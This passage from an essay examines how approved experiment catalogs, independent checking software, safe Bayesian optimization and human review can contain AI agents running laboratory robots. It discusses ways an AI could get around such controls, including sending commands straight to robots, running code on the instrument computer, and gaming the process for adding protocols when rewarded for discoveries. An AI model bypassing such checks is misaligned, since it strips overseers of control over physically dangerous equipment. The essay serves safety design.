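2. The AI picks an entry and fills in the values, such as strain 12 at 30 °C with half a gram of nutrient.
3. A separate program compares the values with the approved ranges. It rejects a request for 37 °C and reports why.
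4. The incubators and robots accept instructions only from the checking program.
5. Everything else goes to a person, including requests for a higher temperature or for a procedure that the catalog doesn't contain.

The check in step 3 only requires a program to compare numbers, so it is much simpler than the guardrail in the Scientist AI, which has to estimate how likely a proposal is to cause harm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) likewise says that known limits are straightforward to respect when tuning machines, because one can check a setting before trying it. Without step 4, the AI could bypass the catalog by sending instructions straight to the robots.

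*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at the University of Toronto. People prepared 28 small wells to find which of six oxidants, and how much of it, was best for making a dye. An AI agent chose which well to measure next on an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and weighs their molecules. Beforehand, a researcher approved the goal, the measuring method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. One program checked each request against these limits, and another, on the instrument's computer, checked the method against an approved list. At one point the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

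The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to inject. After the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 involved scheduling problems, such as a full queue or a well that was already waiting. The agent never asked for an unapproved method, so the trial is good evidence that the checks work in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how well they would work against an agent trying to get around them. Nobody tested the emergency stop.

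Liu and colleagues also point out that their checks are operational, not chemical. The software can check whether a request is within the approved limits, but not whether the experiment is dangerous. The experts have to judge that earlier, when they approve the catalog entry.

### A robot with 360 experiments to choose from

Choosing experiments from a fixed set is an old idea in automated science. Before Adam, Ross King's group built a simpler robot, described in 2004 in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. It had to rediscover which yeast genes code for which enzymes in one well-known pathway. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains, each missing one gene, and nine of the 22 chemicals in the pathway. It could add one or two chemicals to the growth medium, which gives 9 + 36 = 45 media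 for each strain and 360 experiments in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the group allowed the robot five rounds, or about ten days.

The chemicals differed enormously in price. The cheapest had a relative cost of 10 and the dearest 9,375, so the robot had to weigh what a test would teach against what it would cost. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give the rule. For each test t, the robot estimated the total cost of finishing the task:

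cost(t) = price of t + average price of the other tests × [p × J(growth) + (1 − p) × J(no growth)]

Here p is the probability that the yeast grows, and J is roughly the number of further yes-or-no tests needed to single out one hypothesis after that result. J = −Σ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋, where p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. J is a rounded version of entropy, so the rule is related to expected information gain but also accounts for monetary cost.

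Suppose eight enzymes are equally likely and the other tests cost 100 on average. A test that costs 10 can only separate one enzyme from the other seven. Seven hypotheses need three more tests, so its estimated total is

10 + 100 × (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 3) = 272.5.

A test that costs 53 divides the enzymes into two groups of four. Either result leaves two more tests at 100 each, for a total of 53 + 100 × 2 = 253. The robot would choose this test, although it costs five times as much as the cheap one. If it cost 190, the total would be 390 and the robot would choose the cheap test.

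The group compared this rule with two simpler ones. Yuval Dror's newspaper report, which accompanies Papello's *Meet the scientist robot*, gives the accuracy that each one reached:

| How the robot chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The cost rule | 79.5% |
| Always the cheapest remaining test | 73.9% |
| At random | 57.4% |

The difference in cost was much larger, about threefold compared with the cheapest-test rule and a hundredfold compared with random choice. The accuracy is also better than it looks, because the growth tests were unreliable. King and colleagues estimated the noise at about 25 percent. Most of it came from the robot not being in a sterile room and the plates contaminating one another.

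Nine graduate students in computer science and biology tried the same task. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes the group's finding that the robot and the best of these students needed about the same number of rounds to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. The robot did better on cost. Mike Young, who helped design the comparison, told Papello that people tend to pick more expensive experiments if they think the results will be worth it.

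The list also prevented the robot from finishing. For five of the eight genes, it ended with two to four candidate enzymes, and the chemicals that could have narrowed them down weren't in stock. One gene, YDR007W, still had three candidates. If they were equally likely, that left log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty, which no experiment on the list could reduce.

A program can detect by itself when no protocol in the catalog will help it choose between theories, because several theories are still plausible but every protocol has an expected information gain of zero. It can then request a new protocol from people. This works only when the right theory is among those the program is comparing.

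Adam repeated the same task with full automation and did slightly better, according to its *Supporting Online Material*. To investigate new genes, its software looked for chemicals within two reactions of the relevant enzyme and compared them with its list of available chemicals. For the enzyme in the lysine pathway, three were available. The University of Cambridge credits two biologists with designing the basic format of Adam's experiments, including the media and growth conditions. Adam therefore had something like a catalog with one protocol and very many settings.

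A fixed catalog can allow more experiments than a robot could ever run. King and colleagues planned to stock about 500 chemicals and calculated that testing every pair on every yeast gene would take 1.5 billion experiments. At a thousand experiments a day, that would take about 4,100 years, or half as long if each pair is counted only once.

A modern language model can also choose well from a short list. Liu and colleagues replayed their dye experiment on a simulated instrument, which returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, typically reached the best well on about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It identified the best well in every replay that allowed at least eight injections. When it was allowed enough injections to measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate and reached the best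 one on the 21st. King's group tested its robot against a sensible, simple rule, but Liu and colleagues compared the agent only with chance. Their result therefore doesn't show that the task needed a language model.

### What the checking software looks for

Cloud laboratories already use the second and third steps of the catalog, mainly to avoid wasting plates. Smith and colleagues explain that staff at Ginkgo Bioworks wrote all the robots' protocols, and GPT-5 filled in a form for each plate. Each form had to match a *schema*, a machine-readable description of what a valid form contains. The schema covered the layout of the plate, the controls, the number of copies of each mixture, which reagents were in stock, and how much of each GPT-5 could use. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed the check.

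A schema catches only the mistakes someone has written a rule against. GPT-5 designed a plate whose only added reagents were two sugars. The experiment was pointless, but it passed because the schema allowed sugar.

Several groups have proposed similar safety checks. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes one based on a framework called Safe-SDL. Before any robot moves, software tests each plan in a simulated copy of the laboratory against limits that include how much each container can hold, how fast a machine may stir, how much room a robot needs to move, and which chemicals must not come into contact.

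*LabGuard* (2026) turns safety rules written in ordinary language into programs that detect violations. For example, if a robot is about to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the program blocks the transfer because the mixture would give off chlorine gas. Both chemicals are common in laboratories, so a list of chemicals the AI may use, with no rules about combining them, would permit both.

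*LabEvolver* (2026) checks every action against the current state of the experiment. An action must be well formed, fit the procedure's current stage, and be physically possible. For example, a robot arm can't pick up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. This is stricter than a list of permitted actions, because picking up the meter is fine at other times.

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) treats the schema as the lowest of four layers of protection, below hardware interlocks, operator approval, and facility rules. A hardware interlock, such as a switch that cuts off a laser when someone opens the door, still works if the software approves something by mistake.

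The software that links the AI to the instrument in that design accepts commands from any program that calls it, so somebody has to keep unauthorised programs off the instrument's computer. This is a serious weakness if the AI can write and run code there. The catalog limits what the AI can do with the equipment through the approved route, but not its knowledge or reasoning. A general model choosing yeast experiments from a catalog still has knowledge of passwords and laboratory managers. Yudkowsky's halfway case has a different kind of limit, because that system can reason about causes in only one preprogrammed domain.

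For this reason, the final check should run on a computer that the AI can't change. Liu and colleagues ran part of their check on the instrument's computer, which the agent couldn't reach directly. At Ginkgo, the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the schema in the later rounds so that it could use more of the experimental data. Reading the rules makes them easier for an AI to follow and does no harm as long as the AI can't edit the copy that controls the robots.

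### Widening a range from data

Experts who don't know where the danger begins will probably approve narrow ranges. *Safe Bayesian optimization* is a mathematical method for widening a range as measurements come in. Engineers developed much of it for tuning robots and other machines, where a bad setting can break the equipment. The best-known version is SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain how it works. Let f(x) be some measure of safety at setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. Nobody knows f in advance. After t measurements, a statistical model gives an estimate μ_t(x) for each setting and an uncertainty σ_t(x). The algorithm calculates a cautious lower bound,

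ℓ_t(x) = μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x),

and permits a setting only if ℓ_t(x) ≥ h. A larger β_t means more caution. The algorithm begins with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. As *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) describes, it then looks within the permitted set for settings that might be the best, and for settings that might allow it to permit more.

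The method guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, such as 99 percent, that no experiment falls below h. This guarantee depends on the lower bounds being correct at every setting and every step. To choose a large enough β_t, the user has to know a limit on the unknown function's *norm*, a measure of how complicated and changeable the function is. The norm is defined in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a collection of functions with a certain kind of smoothness.

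Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. As far as they know, earlier implementations replaced the proper formula for β_t with a constant, usually 2, which loses the guarantee. Their longer study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), also proposes a version that assumes only that the function can't change faster than a known rate (a Lipschitz bound) and that the measurement error can't exceed a known size.

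Take a sealed vessel that must stay below its pressure limit. Let f be the remaining margin in bar, so that h is zero. At 40 °C, which people know to be safe, the gauge shows a margin of 5 bar and is never wrong by more than 0.5. If the margin can't shrink by more than 0.3 bar per degree, then at a higher temperature T

margin ≥ 4.5 − 0.3 × (T − 40).

This stays at or above zero up to 55 °C, so the permitted range grows by 15 degrees. If a run at 55 °C then shows a margin of 3 bar, the true margin is at least 2.5 bar, and the range extends to about 63 °C.

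Now suppose that a side reaction begins at 58 °C and raises the pressure by 1 bar per degree. If the margin is 2.6 bar at 58 °C, the pressure will be 2.4 bar over the limit at 63 °C. The algorithm would have permitted that run because it relies on an assumption, which someone supplied, that the margin never shrinks so quickly. Researchers might also run an experiment to look for unknown side reactions, so the assumption is most likely to fail where the chemistry is new.

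*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that people seldom know the rate of change or the size of the error either. It estimates the norm from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability, under its own assumptions. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for each step. Both approaches still need an initial set of safe settings. In a laboratory, this could be the range that experts have approved.

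A search that moves only through safe settings can also miss the best one. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that with a poor starting set and a cautious rule, the algorithm may find only the best setting it can reach. If 40 to 57 °C is safe, 58 to 75 °C is dangerous, and the best yield is at 80 °C, a search that starts in the lower range will never reach 80 °C. *GoSafe* (2021) can explore more widely by tracking a robot's state as well as its settings. This is useful if someone can tell that a trial is going wrong and stop it in time, which may not be possible with a sealed vessel.

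### Approving steps does not approve sequences

SafeOpt also assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes its setting as one where decisions don't change the system's state. If each run weakens the vessel slightly, a temperature that was safe in early runs may be unsafe in later ones.

Catalogs have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a catalog has 50 protocols, each with three settings that can take ten values. The number of single runs is

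50 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 50,000.

A person who spent a minute on each could review them all in about 21 working weeks. But the AI can run one after another, and the number of sequences of three is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

A computer checking a million of these every second would need about four years, and it would need a criterion to check them against.

In a catalog of 50 approved protocols, one might add acid to a well, another might add bicarbonate, and a third might seal the plate. Any two of these are harmless together. But if the robot runs all three in that order, the acid and bicarbonate produce carbon dioxide that can't escape and may burst the seal. A table of every pair of protocols would have 2,500 entries, which is manageable, but it wouldn't reveal this problem. A table of triples would have 125,000 entries. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about ten years,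 even without considering the protocols' settings.

It is easier to limit how one run can affect another. If every run starts with fresh materials in a clean container and its product is discarded, runs can interact only through the equipment and shared supplies. Approving the 50,000 single runs then covers most of what can happen. Adam worked roughly like this. Its growth tests started with strains from a freezer and ended when the plates were full of yeast. But under this limit a chemist couldn't use the product of one reaction as the starting material for the next, which rules out a great deal of chemistry.

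A compromise is to approve which protocols may use the product of which others. If the product of each of the 50 protocols may go into only two others, there are 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 chains of three protocols. Experts could review these in about a week at ten minutes each, although they would have to consider the whole range of settings for each chain. They could also cap the total amount of each material the AI uses, since many small quantities can add up to a large one.

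*LabEvolver* checks each action against the present state instead of reviewing sequences in advance. This check would stop the robot from sealing the plate if the software had information that the well was still giving off gas. The method therefore depends on how much information the software has about what is in the well.

### Samples that aren't what the label says

In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the conditions a system commands, those that actually occur, and those its instruments observe. A checking program normally has access only to the commanded conditions. At Ginkgo, the standard incubation lasted 20 hours, but Smith and colleagues mention that it sometimes stretched to 30 when the laboratory was busy. In the dye experiment, two wells never gave usable data, probably because the sample transfer had failed. The requests to measure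 them were still valid, because the wells and the method were both on the approved list.

Those discrepancies were harmless, but an unknown sample may not be. An expert who approves "heat to 60 °C" has some material in mind. The step may be safe for salt water but dangerous for a flammable solvent. Someone who brings in soil from an old factory, or the residue of a failed reaction, can't say whether the sample is more like the salt water or the solvent.

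One answer is to accept only materials that people have already identified. Another is to make identification the first protocol in the catalog, using a very small amount in a closed container, and to let the result determine which other protocols become available. Xu and colleagues recommend treating diagnosis as an action with its own costs and risks, including changing the sample. If there is only a drop, the test may use it all.

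Faults cause a similar difficulty. A catalog can include routine checks, such as repeating a measurement, running a blank, or measuring a substance with known properties. These checks will find many faults, but a person has to come up with unforeseen corrections, such as setting the rats' corridor in sand. In the dye experiment, the researcher asked the agent to try the two failed wells again. The agent resubmitted one, but the software correctly refused because somebody was using the instrument directly, and both wells ended without a result.

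### Pressure to add entries

About 20 minutes after approving the limits for the dye experiment, the researcher raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30 so that every well would be measured. The system had no procedure for amending approved limits, so the change went straight into the stored record without a second approval. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation. The change did no harm, and wanting to measure every well was reasonable, but it bypassed the approval process in the study's only physical experiment.

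Pressure to expand the catalog can also come from the AI, as when GPT-5 requested more than 20 unlisted reagents at Ginkgo. The requests were useful, and people granted some of them for good reason. A catalog is hard to keep fixed because the expected benefit of each addition is easy to see, while the new risks are spread over combinations that nobody has examined. Adding one protocol to the catalog of 50 creates 1,000 new possible single runs and about 7.7 trillion new sequences of three runs.

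If developers reward an AI for what its experiments reveal, it could learn to exploit the process for adding protocols, since it does better with a longer list. Having someone outside the project approve additions can reduce this danger, as can starting each new protocol with a narrow range of allowed settings. Approval also needs to be reasonably quick, because researchers who have to wait three months for a harmless change will find a way to make it without approval.

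### Which sciences could work from a catalog?

The information lost by using a catalog is the difference in expected gain between the best possible experiment and the best one on the list. Sometimes this loss only slows research. In the earlier example of two tests for a gene, the biologist who had only the weak Test B could make up for it with about 28 runs. But for YDR007W, no number of repeats with the nine available chemicals would have separated the last three enzymes. A catalog of the usual growth tests would have stopped the *MET15* biologists in the same way.

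A catalog therefore works best when people already know which variables matter, can measure the result reliably, and can start each run with fresh material. Many useful projects meet these conditions, including finding out what genes do, testing drugs on cultured cells, improving a recipe for a protein or a material, and checking whether a designed protein attaches to its target. Most results from self-driving laboratories come from work of this kind. Much of the medical benefit people hope to get from scientific AI could also come from it, at least in the stages before a drug reaches patients.

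A catalog is a poor fit for research that needs a new instrument, like the first detection of gravitational waves, for fieldwork with unidentified samples, and for the early study of a puzzling effect, when finding out what to vary is most of the work. Clinical trials are partly suited to a catalog. An ethics committee approves a protocol with permitted doses, and the investigators have to ask before they change it, but each new drug needs a new entry and a fresh judgement about its risks.

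A laboratory can use a catalog for most of its work and have people decide on the rest. How well this works depends on how often the AI needs something that isn't listed. The robot scientist Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day. If one in a thousand required an exception, one person could review it carefully. If one in twenty did, people would face 50 requests a day and would probably start approving them without reading them properly.
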